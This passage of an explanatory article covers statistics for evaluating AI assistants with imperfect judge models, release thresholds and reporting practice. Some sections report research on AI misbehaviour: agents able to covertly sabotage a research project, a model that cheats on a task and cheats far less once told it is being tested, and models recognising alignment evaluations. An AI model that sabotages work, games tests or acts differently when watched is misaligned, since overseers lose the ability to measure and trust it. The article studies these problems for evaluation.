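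The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The nine actual judges were all wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the estimate for independent judges, even when those methods could use the correct answers.

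Kohli identified the best judge only after seeing the results, and it wasn't the same model on every task. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first task was about 67.5 percent, so an evaluator who picked one at random would usually have done worse than the panel. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable. The judges were especially likely to report a contradiction where most people didn't, and they may have applied a stricter standard. Even then, adding judges that apply the same standard would not bring the panel's answers closer to people's.

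A panel can still reduce errors that its members don't share, such as each judge's preference for its own answers. In the medical study, the panel's ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out. But voting didn't remove the leniency that all the judges shared. All four judges passed 31 of the 50 answers that people had labelled, and clinician O failed 8 of those 31.

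The panel passed 16 answers that O failed when a pass required two votes, and 8 when it required all four. Requiring all four votes brought the panel about as close to O as Grok was on its own (kappa of 0.56 and 0.55, respectively). But the panel then also failed more answers that clinician G found acceptable, 9 instead of 3.

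## Deciding on release with an imperfect judge

Before releasing a new version of its assistant, the shop has to decide whether wrong replies are rare enough, and it may not need an exact accuracy figure to do so. Suppose the developers have greatly improved the assistant, and the manager will release it only if fewer than 5 percent of its replies are wrong. As before, the judge fails, or flags, 70 percent of wrong replies and 5 percent of correct ones.

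### The null hypothesis and the two wrong decisions

Statisticians treat such a decision as a hypothesis test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. For the shop, the null hypothesis is that at least 5 percent of the assistant's replies are wrong. If such an assistant would be very unlikely to get results this good, the shop rejects the null hypothesis and releases the new version.

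The shop can wrongly approve an assistant whose failure rate is at or above the limit (a type I error) or wrongly hold back one whose failure rate is below it (a type II error). Testing at 95 percent confidence means keeping the chance of a wrong approval to 5 percent or less. That chance is highest when the assistant's failure rate is exactly at the limit, which is also 5 percent, so the shop calculates the chance for that rate.

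The shop could instead presume that the assistant is acceptable until the test shows otherwise, but this would reward careless testing. With only ten cases, the shop would need to see three failures to reject, at the same confidence level, the claim that the assistant fails no more than 5 percent of the time. An assistant that got one reply in five wrong would be released about two times in three. If the shop must show that the assistant is safe, ten cases can never be enough, because an assistant that fails 5 percent of the time passes all ten 60 percent of the time.

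The 5 percent applies to a single test. If the developers try five versions in turn, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one is approved is about 22 percent. The confidence level also isn't the share of approved systems that are acceptable, since every approval will be wrong if every version the shop tests is at the limit.

### From 59 cases to 340

With a perfect oracle, the simplest rule is to approve the assistant if it passes all of n independent cases. An assistant at the 5 percent failure limit does so with probability 0.95^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 59.

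Suppose the judge catches only 70 percent of failures but raises no false alarms. At the 5 percent failure limit, it flags only 3.5 percent of replies, so the shop needs 85 clean cases to bring 0.965^n below 5 percent. If the shop stopped at 59, the chance of a wrong approval would be 12 percent.

Evaluators don't always allow for this. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through a simulated scenario in which an agent could secretly sabotage a research project. A GPT-5.5 judge found no covert sabotage by ten of the twelve models in 20 runs each. If the judge were perfect, 20 clean runs would support only the claim that a model sabotages the project in less than 14 percent of runs. If the judge caught 70 percent of the sabotage, that limit would rise to 20 percent. The paper does say that its confidence intervals leave out the judge's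 errors, and it doesn't present the result as a certificate of safety.

The shop's real judge also flags 5 percent of correct replies, so the shop shouldn't require a suite with no flags. Even a flawless assistant would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 59 cases without one. At the limit, where 5 percent of replies are wrong, the judge flags 70 percent of the wrong replies and 5 percent of the correct ones, or about 8.3 percent of all replies. If 1 percent of replies are wrong, it flags about 5.7 percent.

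Strictly speaking, 35 clean cases would be enough to reject the null hypothesis, since an assistant at the limit would now rarely manage even that many. But a flawless assistant would manage it only 17 percent of the time. The shop has to accept some flags and check whether there are clearly fewer than an assistant at the limit would get. The table shows rules that are about equally likely to approve an assistant with a 1 percent failure rate, if the shop knows the judge's error rates exactly:

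| Oracle | Flagged at a 5% failure rate | Flagged at a 1% failure rate | Rule for approval | Chance of approval at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5% | 1% | 59 cases, no flags | 55% |
| Catches 70% of failures, no false alarms | 3.5% | 0.7% | 85 cases, no flags | 55% |
| Catches 70% of failures, flags 5% of correct replies | 8.3% | 5.7% | 340 cases, at most 19 flags | 54% |

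The false alarms do much more harm than the missed failures. They add about 5 percentage points to the flag rate of good and bad assistants alike, so the shop has to distinguish 5.7 percent from 8.3 percent instead of 0.7 percent from 3.5 percent.

All three rules block a good assistant almost half the time, but running more cases would reduce this. With a perfect oracle, the shop could run 124 cases and allow up to two failures. It would then approve an assistant with a 1 percent failure rate 87 percent of the time, at the same risk of a wrong approval. With the real judge, the shop could run 1,000 cases and approve the assistant if the judge flagged less than 6.8 percent of them. An assistant with a 1 percent failure rate would then pass about 95 percent of the time.

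### When the judge's error rates are estimates

The shop can only estimate the judge's error rates from its calibration set. If it overestimates how often the judge flags correct replies, it will expect too many flags at the limit and could approve a bad assistant. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test that accounts for this uncertainty.

The evaluator first estimates the judge's specificity q0 and sensitivity q1 from a calibration set, here a small random sample of outputs. The judge alone then labels a much larger sample of n outputs, and the evaluator records the share it flags.

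The next step is to translate the limit into the judge's terms. If L is the highest acceptable failure rate, the judge should flag this share of outputs at the limit:

r = L·q0 + (1 − L)(1 − q1).

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, but Feng and colleagues use it to adjust the limit rather than the judge's result. They then compare the uncorrected result with the adjusted limit.

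They then lower the threshold to allow for chance. If people labelled m0 wrong outputs and m1 correct ones, the threshold for 95 percent confidence is

c = r − 1.645 × √[ r(1 − r)/n + L²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − L)²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ].

The three terms under the square root represent the same sources of uncertainty as in the corrected accuracy: the judge's verdicts, its specificity and its sensitivity. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because only errors in one direction lead to a wrong approval. The evaluator approves the system if the share of flagged outputs is below c. With fewer human labels, c is lower and approval is harder to get.

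The shop has labels for 100 wrong and 100 correct replies from earlier versions. For 1,000 test replies, r is 8.25 percent and the three terms are 0.000076, 0.000005 and 0.000429. The threshold is therefore 4.5 percent. It would be 6.8 percent if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly. The judge flags 5 percent of correct replies, so the shop would hold back even a flawless assistant more than half the time. It would approve an assistant with a 1 percent failure rate less than a third of the time.

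Almost all the uncertainty comes from the third term, the judge's treatment of correct replies. If the staff labelled 1,000 correct replies instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 6.4 percent, and the 1 percent assistant would pass about three times in four.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong approval is at most the chosen 5 percent plus an approximation error. This guarantee is weaker than the strict control at the chosen level that they describe, because the theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which shrinks only with the square roots of n, m0 and m1. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small, and suggest exact methods for those cases. A random sample of 200 replies from an assistant with a 1 percent failure rate would contain about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate how many failures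 the judge catches.

The shop could avoid that shortage by using its old labels, as in the calculation above, but Fiedler's results show how misleading labels from a different system can be. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and then to calibrate it. The judge that looks best on those labels does so partly by luck, so its estimated error rates will tend to be too low and wrong approvals will become more common.

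### When human labels alone are better

The staff could also skip the judge, label 200 random replies from the new version and approve the version if no more than four are wrong. An assistant at the limit would pass this test less than 3 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent failure rate would pass 95 percent of the time. These results are far better than those of the test with the judge, which also needed 200 labels.

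Feng and colleagues work out when the judge is worth adding. If f is the true failure rate, then with large samples their test is more likely to approve an acceptable system than the same number of human labels alone if

(q0 + q1 − 1)² > [ L²·q0(1 − q0)/f + (1 − L)²·q1(1 − q1)/(1 − f) ] / [ f(1 − f) ].

The left side is the square of Youden's J. For the shop's judge it is 0.42, and the right side is 9.7 for a limit of 5 percent and a true failure rate of 1 percent, so the judge would have to be much better. Even a judge that never flagged a correct reply would need to catch more than 96 percent of failures.

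The condition is much easier to meet when failures are common. If the limit is 25 percent and the true failure rate is 15 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of correct outputs meets the condition, with 0.72 on the left side and 0.54 on the right. When failures are rare, human labels are already very informative. For example, two failures in 200 labelled replies are hard to reconcile with a 5 percent failure rate. A judge's false alarms, however, can easily outnumber the real failures. A judge therefore helps least with the most reliable systems, which are also the most likely to be close to release.

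The shop can still use such a judge to pick out, from thousands of replies, the ones that staff should read. But the judge's verdicts can't replace human labels in this decision.

The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* fit the theory. In a simulation with a 25 percent limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the test beat one using human labels alone only when the judge caught many failures and raised few false alarms. Feng and colleagues then tried the test on three public datasets with human labels. On two, small language models classified online comments as toxic or hateful, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the classifications. On the third, SafeRLHF, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters judged answers from Alpaca-7B.

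The rate of wrong approvals stayed at about 5 percent. With a good judge, the test held back far fewer acceptable systems than a test using human labels alone, and its advantage was greater for the less capable classifiers, as the condition predicts. The models are all small by current standards, so the experiments support the statistics but provide little evidence about how good today's judges are.

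Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of precision because their method estimates the judge's error rates explicitly, which helps an evaluator choose between judges or see why a test is failing good systems. In one comparison, combining several prompts for the judge gave a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms than either of two prompts used alone. No practical method matched a version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates. Most of the gap comes from having to estimate those rates from a limited number of human labels.

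### When a system recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, even a perfect oracle will correctly pass outputs that are poor evidence of what users will get. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. No number of extra cases or human labels would reveal such a gap between test and use if the model could recognise every case as a test.

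Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. To see whether it did, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which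 direction. Without that estimate, nobody can adjust a measured failure rate for evaluation awareness.

The same problem affects the case Anthropic made for its earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report.

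Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In the shop's case, 85 clean verdicts count as evidence because a judge that catches 70 percent of failures would probably have flagged at least one reply from an assistant whose failure rate was at the limit. Jurkovic and colleagues had no comparable detection rate for Anthropic's methods, so they couldn't infer how low the risk was from the absence of alarming findings.

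## How to report an evaluation result

Jurkovic and colleagues could point out what was missing from Anthropic's argument because they had read the company's internal report. Most people who rely on an evaluation see far less, often only a percentage. If the shop announces that its assistant scored 80 percent, a reader can't tell how far off that figure might be. The reader also can't tell whether the figure describes the 1,000 test questions or the questions customers will ask next month.

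### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give these two quantities separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

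The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the confidence intervals differ. Suppose a system always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. Its accuracy is 80 percent. The formula from Zhou and colleagues, which separates variation between questions from variation between runs, gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
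|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±7.8 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±6.6 points |
| Unlimited | ±0 points | ±6.5 points |

Only 20 of the 100 questions can give a different result when repeated, so a few repeats are enough to estimate benchmark accuracy precisely. Generalized accuracy stays uncertain because a different set of 100 questions might include more that the system always gets wrong.

Many evaluators run each question once and use the standard formula, which gives ±7.8 points here. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who wants the narrower interval has to run each question more than once, because a single run can't show which results would change on another run.

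The choice between reporting benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can decide whether one model counts as better than another. Two models may differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model does better on this set of science questions, but not that it is better at science questions of this kind.

Even the wider interval assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of similar questions. This is often false, because nobody draws exam questions at random from a list of all possible ones. The shop is in a better position because it can sample from the questions its customers asked.

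### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, system j answers question i correctly with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j − d_i))),

where a_j is the system's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of every system on every question. It usually assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve.

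The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. Averaging several runs per question gave intervals of intermediate width.

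The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving word problems about small tables of data and the other judging whether arguments are logically valid. Some of the table problems were much harder for the models than others, while the argument questions were more alike in difficulty. But the models' answers varied less when they repeated a table problem than when they repeated an argument question. Reporting only the 83 percent would hide this difference.

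The estimated difficulties can also reveal faulty questions. If almost every strong model fails a question, the answer key may be wrong, much as OpenAI found when it audited the coding tasks its model kept failing. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were of little use in predicting which questions the models would find hard.

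The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. For example, a bell curve will badly describe a benchmark that mixes trivial questions with impossible ones. The three benchmarks have answer keys, but when a judge does the scoring, the mixed model doesn't correct for the judge's errors. If a judge marks one system down for its writing style, the model will give that system a lower ability. A small team testing one system on a few dozen questions would gain little from the mixed model. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy is still useful to everyone, because saying which one a figure estimates takes only a sentence.

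### NIST's draft practices

NIST has also drafted more general advice, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims when they report results, according to a comment that researchers at Princeton University sent to the agency. NIST says an interval can cover uncertainty from two sources, the random sampling of a model's outputs and the selection of test questions. It warns that the prompt format and task conditions may add variation that the analysis leaves out. It suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

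The Princeton researchers want the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement, while NIST treats the number of runs per question as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. They also want evaluators to report the worst failures and to say whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. The researchers are partly promoting their own reliability metrics, but saying whether a person will check the work adds no expense. The shop might accept 77 percent accuracy for drafts that staff edit but not for replies that go straight to customers.

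*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and gives more specific advice about graders. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. Evaluators should use the same rubric and grader for every system in a comparison, although Fiedler's biology example showed that this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Evaluators who revise a rubric after seeing some outputs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the rubric improved or the team adjusted it until the score went up.

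NIST does not appear to have replaced the January draft with a final version. The network still cited the draft in July 2026, and the responsible NIST centre's list of updates shows no final version. The newest entry on that list, from 24 November, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announces a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The list is weak evidence, though, because the January draft doesn't clearly appear on it either.

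### Advice from three papers

Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors and reporting a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. Their method assumes that the people who label the calibration set agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, so a report should describe that procedure.

Fiedler offers a checklist of seven items. Evaluators should say whether a result is raw or corrected, and whether it concerns one model or a comparison. They should describe the calibration set, including whether two models share it. They should give intervals and explain which kinds of random variation these cover. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, and the difference in J when comparing two models. The last item is that evaluators should weaken their claim if these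 figures look bad, rather than pick whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate.

Fiedler calculates the intervals with a method called the bootstrap. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. It does this many times, and the spread of the estimates gives the interval. When two versions of a system have answered the same questions, each draw should keep both answers to a question together, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores and part of its effect cancels in the difference.

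Bjarnason and colleagues ask for several runs per task, with pass@k and pass^k alongside the average, and a calculation beforehand of how many runs the comparison needs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator wants to detect an improvement of δ, each system needs roughly

15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers' table covers the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they observed on SWE-bench Verified:

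| Improvement to detect | Runs if σ = 0.7 points | Runs if σ = 1.5 points | Runs if σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers apply to benchmark accuracy, so even 36 runs might leave it unclear which agent is better on new tasks.

All three papers argue that a percentage score needs a measure of uncertainty. They focus on different sources of uncertainty, so the "±" after a score can mean different things. For the shop, ±2.5 points covers the selection of questions and the variation in the assistant's replies, while ±7 points also includes uncertainty in the estimates of the judge's error rates. A reader who sees only "±2.5" may assume that it covers every source of uncertainty.

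The papers differ most over reusing human labels. Lee and colleagues allow an evaluator to apply a judge's error rates to a new system if those rates haven't changed. Fiedler accepts this only with evidence for each system, and collecting that evidence takes much of the effort that reusing labels would save.

### What it would cost to follow all of it

Suppose the shop wants to compare its assistant with a new version and follows every recommendation, including Princeton's request for reworded questions. With 1,000 questions, five wordings of each and five runs per wording, the two versions would produce 50,000 replies in total. The judge could probably grade them all at an acceptable price.

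The human labels are a bigger problem. To find 100 wrong replies from a version that is 77 percent accurate, staff have to read about 430 replies. With two versions and two independent readers, that makes about 1,720 readings. At two minutes each, they would take 57 hours, and the shop would have to start again after the next substantial change to the assistant.

Tests for coding agents need no new labels, but running them takes a lot of computing power. Detecting a one-point difference between two typical agents would take 36 runs of 500 tasks for each agent, or 36,000 attempts in total. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 426,000 tokens per attempt, so at that rate the comparison would take about 15 billion tokens. They acknowledge that organisations with little computing power will struggle to do repeated runs.

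The claim an evaluator wants to make should therefore determine what data they collect. One run of each agent may be enough to claim that one is ten points better on a benchmark, but a claim that an assistant is consistent needs repeated runs of the same questions. When a judge supplies the verdicts, extra labels are often more useful than extra runs. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the shop's interval would be ±6 points with 200 labels and ±3 points with 800.

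### What to state

Most of the items in a good report cost little once the evaluation is finished, because the evaluator already knows them.

| What to state | What the reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The claim, including whether it concerns these cases or similar ones | What the percentage is a percentage of, and which interval is right |
| Where the cases came from and which ones the team removed | Whether they resemble what users will ask |
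| Versions of the system and the judge, with prompts and settings | Whether the result applies to the product now on sale, and how to repeat it |
| Runs per case, and how the report combines them | Whether a pass means success once, usually or every time |
| The oracle, what information it had, and its source of authority | What the team could point to if someone disputed a verdict |
| Who supplied the human labels, and how they settled disagreements | Whose standard the accuracy refers to |
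| The judge's errors on correct and on wrong outputs, as counts | How far to trust the pass rate, and whether the judge treats two systems alike |
| Raw and corrected pass rates | How much of the result depends on the correction |
| Intervals and what they cover | Which kinds of error could still move the result |
| Known blind spots | Whether a missing problem was absent or untested |

Counts are better than rates for reporting the judge's errors, because a reader can work out the interval from the counts. A specificity of 0.70 could mean that the judge rejected 7 of 10 wrong replies or 700 of 1,000. The report should also say how the team chose the calibration set. The shop's 100 correct and 100 wrong replies are useful for measuring the judge's errors, but the shop chose those numbers itself, and a reader who took them for a random sample would think the assistant was right half the time.

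### A bad report and a good one

The shop could describe its evaluation like this:

> Our support assistant passed its evaluation with an accuracy of 80 percent. An advanced AI model checked 1,000 answers against our return policy.

The figures are real, but 80 percent is the share of replies that the judge passed. The best estimate of accuracy is 77 percent, and the true value could easily be 72 percent. The word "passed" suggests that the shop set a standard beforehand, but the report doesn't mention one.

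A better report of the same evaluation might read as follows. The figures are the same as before, and the other details are invented.

> We estimate that version 3.2 of our assistant correctly answers 77 percent of customers' questions about returns (95 percent interval: 70 to 85 percent). This is too low to send replies unchecked, so we recommend using them as drafts for staff. We drew 1,000 questions at random from those that customers asked in English in October 2026. The assistant answered each question once, at temperature 0.7, using the return policy of 1 October. A judge model, given the policy and a rubric written by our returns manager, passed 800 of the 1,000 replies (80 percent). A reply is correct if it gives the right return period and promises nothing that the policy doesn't offer. To measure the judge's errors, two members of staff labelled this version's replies to other customers'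 questions until they had 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. The returns manager settled their disagreements. The judge passed 95 of the correct replies and failed 70 of the wrong ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 80 to 77 percent. About 69 of the 800 replies that passed are probably wrong, and we don't know which. The interval covers the selection of questions, the variation in the assistant's replies and the limited number of human labels, but not mistakes by our staff or changes in what customers ask. We did not test other languages, conversations longer than one message, or whether the tone was friendly. The prompts, model versions, rubric and individual verdicts are attached.

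A manager in a hurry can stop after the first paragraph. An engineer who doubts the correction can repeat it from the counts, and a returns specialist can see exactly how a correct reply was defined and object if they disagree. Reporting all this leaves the shop with a lower estimate and a much wider interval than a competitor that publishes only its raw pass rate. Buyers comparing the two companies should ask for the missing information before concluding that the competitor's assistant is better.

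### Measurement or test

Practitioners disagree about whether an evaluation should produce a pass or a fail. Hughes (2026), in *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement*, describes engineers who conclude that evaluations are unit tests for AI. He thinks this view is useful up to a point, because each case may pass or fail, but the total score is an uncertain estimate of what the system can do. Teams that treat that score as a pass or a fail announce improvements that would disappear if they reran the evaluation the next day.

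His examples come from consulting, where evaluations are often tiny. For one system, a customer's experts supplied only 20 questions with answers. Even 400 questions are often too few to detect the improvements teams care about. If two versions of a system each answer a different set of 400 questions and score around 80 percent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by roughly 5.5 points either way.

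Hughes prefers to report a probability, such as "B is probably better, about 72% likely", because that is what people in a meeting want to know. A confidence interval doesn't provide this probability. To calculate it, an evaluator must start with a prior, which describes what seemed plausible before the test, and update it with the results. Suppose a system gets 47 of 50 questions right. The standard formula gives an interval from 87 to 101 percent, but accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Hughes uses a mild prior, equivalent to having already seen two right answers and two wrong ones, which gives a 95 percent probability that the accuracy is between about 82 and 97 percent.

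This is easier to understand, but it depends on the prior, so a report should state the prior too. The calculation also treats the verdicts as correct unless the evaluator accounts for the judge's errors. Hughes points out that no statistical method can fix an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, argues that the judge itself needs testing. He complains that most teams ask a language model to rate outputs from 1 to 5 and then trust the numbers. He would treat the judge like any other classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Subject experts label 100 outputs as pass or fail, and the team uses some of them to improve the judge's instructions. The team holds back the rest to measure the judge's errors, to avoid the kind of overly favorable estimate that Feng and colleagues warned about.

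Husain recommends measuring precision and recall. If "pass" is the category of interest, recall is the same as sensitivity, and precision is the share of passed outputs that are correct. Precision changes with the share of all outputs that are correct. The shop's judge has a precision of 76 percent on the calibration set, where half the replies are correct, and about 91 percent on the 1,000 test replies. Specificity is therefore better to report than precision if anyone will use the figure to correct a pass rate.

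A hundred labels are enough to identify a terrible judge but too few to measure a decent one precisely. If the shop set aside 50 random replies, only about 12 would be wrong, so an estimated specificity of 0.70 would be uncertain by about 26 percentage points either way.

Other practitioners want a clear threshold because somebody has to decide whether to release the product. PromptLayer's *how large organizations and enetrrpises standardize llm benchmarks* recommends running evaluations automatically whenever the software changes, with minimum levels for quality and safety and limits on cost and delay. The company sells tools for this, but its reasons are sensible. A rule the team agreed on in advance is harder to relax when a deadline approaches. PromptLayer also wants a written reason whenever someone removes a failing case, which would stop a team from raising its score by deleting cases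 its system fails.

These views are compatible, and Hughes himself accepts that a suite can have a release gate. But if the gate depends only on the score, a version whose long-run pass rate is exactly at the threshold will get through about half the time. The shop can avoid this by comparing the threshold with the whole interval. If it requires an accuracy of 65 percent, an interval from 70 to 85 percent is a pass. If it requires 90 percent, the same interval is a fail. If it requires 75 percent, the result is inconclusive, and the shop can label more replies or hold the release. It needs to decide beforehand which of these it will do, or it will soon start releasing versions with inconclusive results.

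### Checks that can stay exact

Some requirements need no judge. In the shop's case, ordinary code could check that:

- the reply has the required format and isn't too long
- any link leads to an existing page on the shop's website
- the refund equals the price minus the postage
- the database contains the right return request, and no other order has changed.

For these checks, the calculation doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The assistant may still behave differently on the next run, and the test cases may still omit an important situation. But when a check fails, the team can see exactly what was wrong, and developers have a fixed target.

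Code can run many of these checks on live replies as well as in the evaluation. If the refund in a draft reply is wrong, the software can stop the message before the customer sees it. The shop then depends less on an estimate of how often the assistant miscalculates. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models when Princeton's researchers had a language model examine transcripts from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark.

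Exact checks still need correct expected values. Some of τ-bench's expected answers were wrong, so agents that had confidently done the right thing were marked wrong and looked overconfident. With the faulty tasks removed, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

A team can also rely too much on exact checks because they are convenient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation pushes evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score. An assistant might get every refund right and still give customers confusing advice. The shop should therefore report the exact checks separately from the judge's verdicts, because in a combined average a perfect score for format could hide a poor one for advice.

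### A minimum for a small team

A team of two or three people can't do everything in the table of intervals and error rates, but it can produce an honest result in about a day:

1. Write down the claim and the release rule before running anything.
2. Use code for every requirement that has an exact answer.
3. Choose 100 replies at random from the current version. Ask someone who knows the subject to label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
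4. Use those labels for the main result. Report how often the judge agreed, separately for correct and wrong replies, and use the judge mainly to find other replies worth reading.
5. Run 20 of the cases five times each, and report how many gave mixed results.
6. Save the replies, prompts and model versions.

Labelling 100 replies at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. If the expert accepts 77 of them, the interval is about 8 points either way, nearly as narrow as the one in the longer report, which used 200 labels.

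The shop's result would then fit in a few lines:

> Our returns manager read 100 randomly chosen replies to October's questions and found 77 correct, so we estimate an accuracy of 69 to 85 percent. One person did all the labelling. When we ran 20 of the questions five times each, the assistant gave both correct and wrong replies to four of them. We tested only single messages in English.
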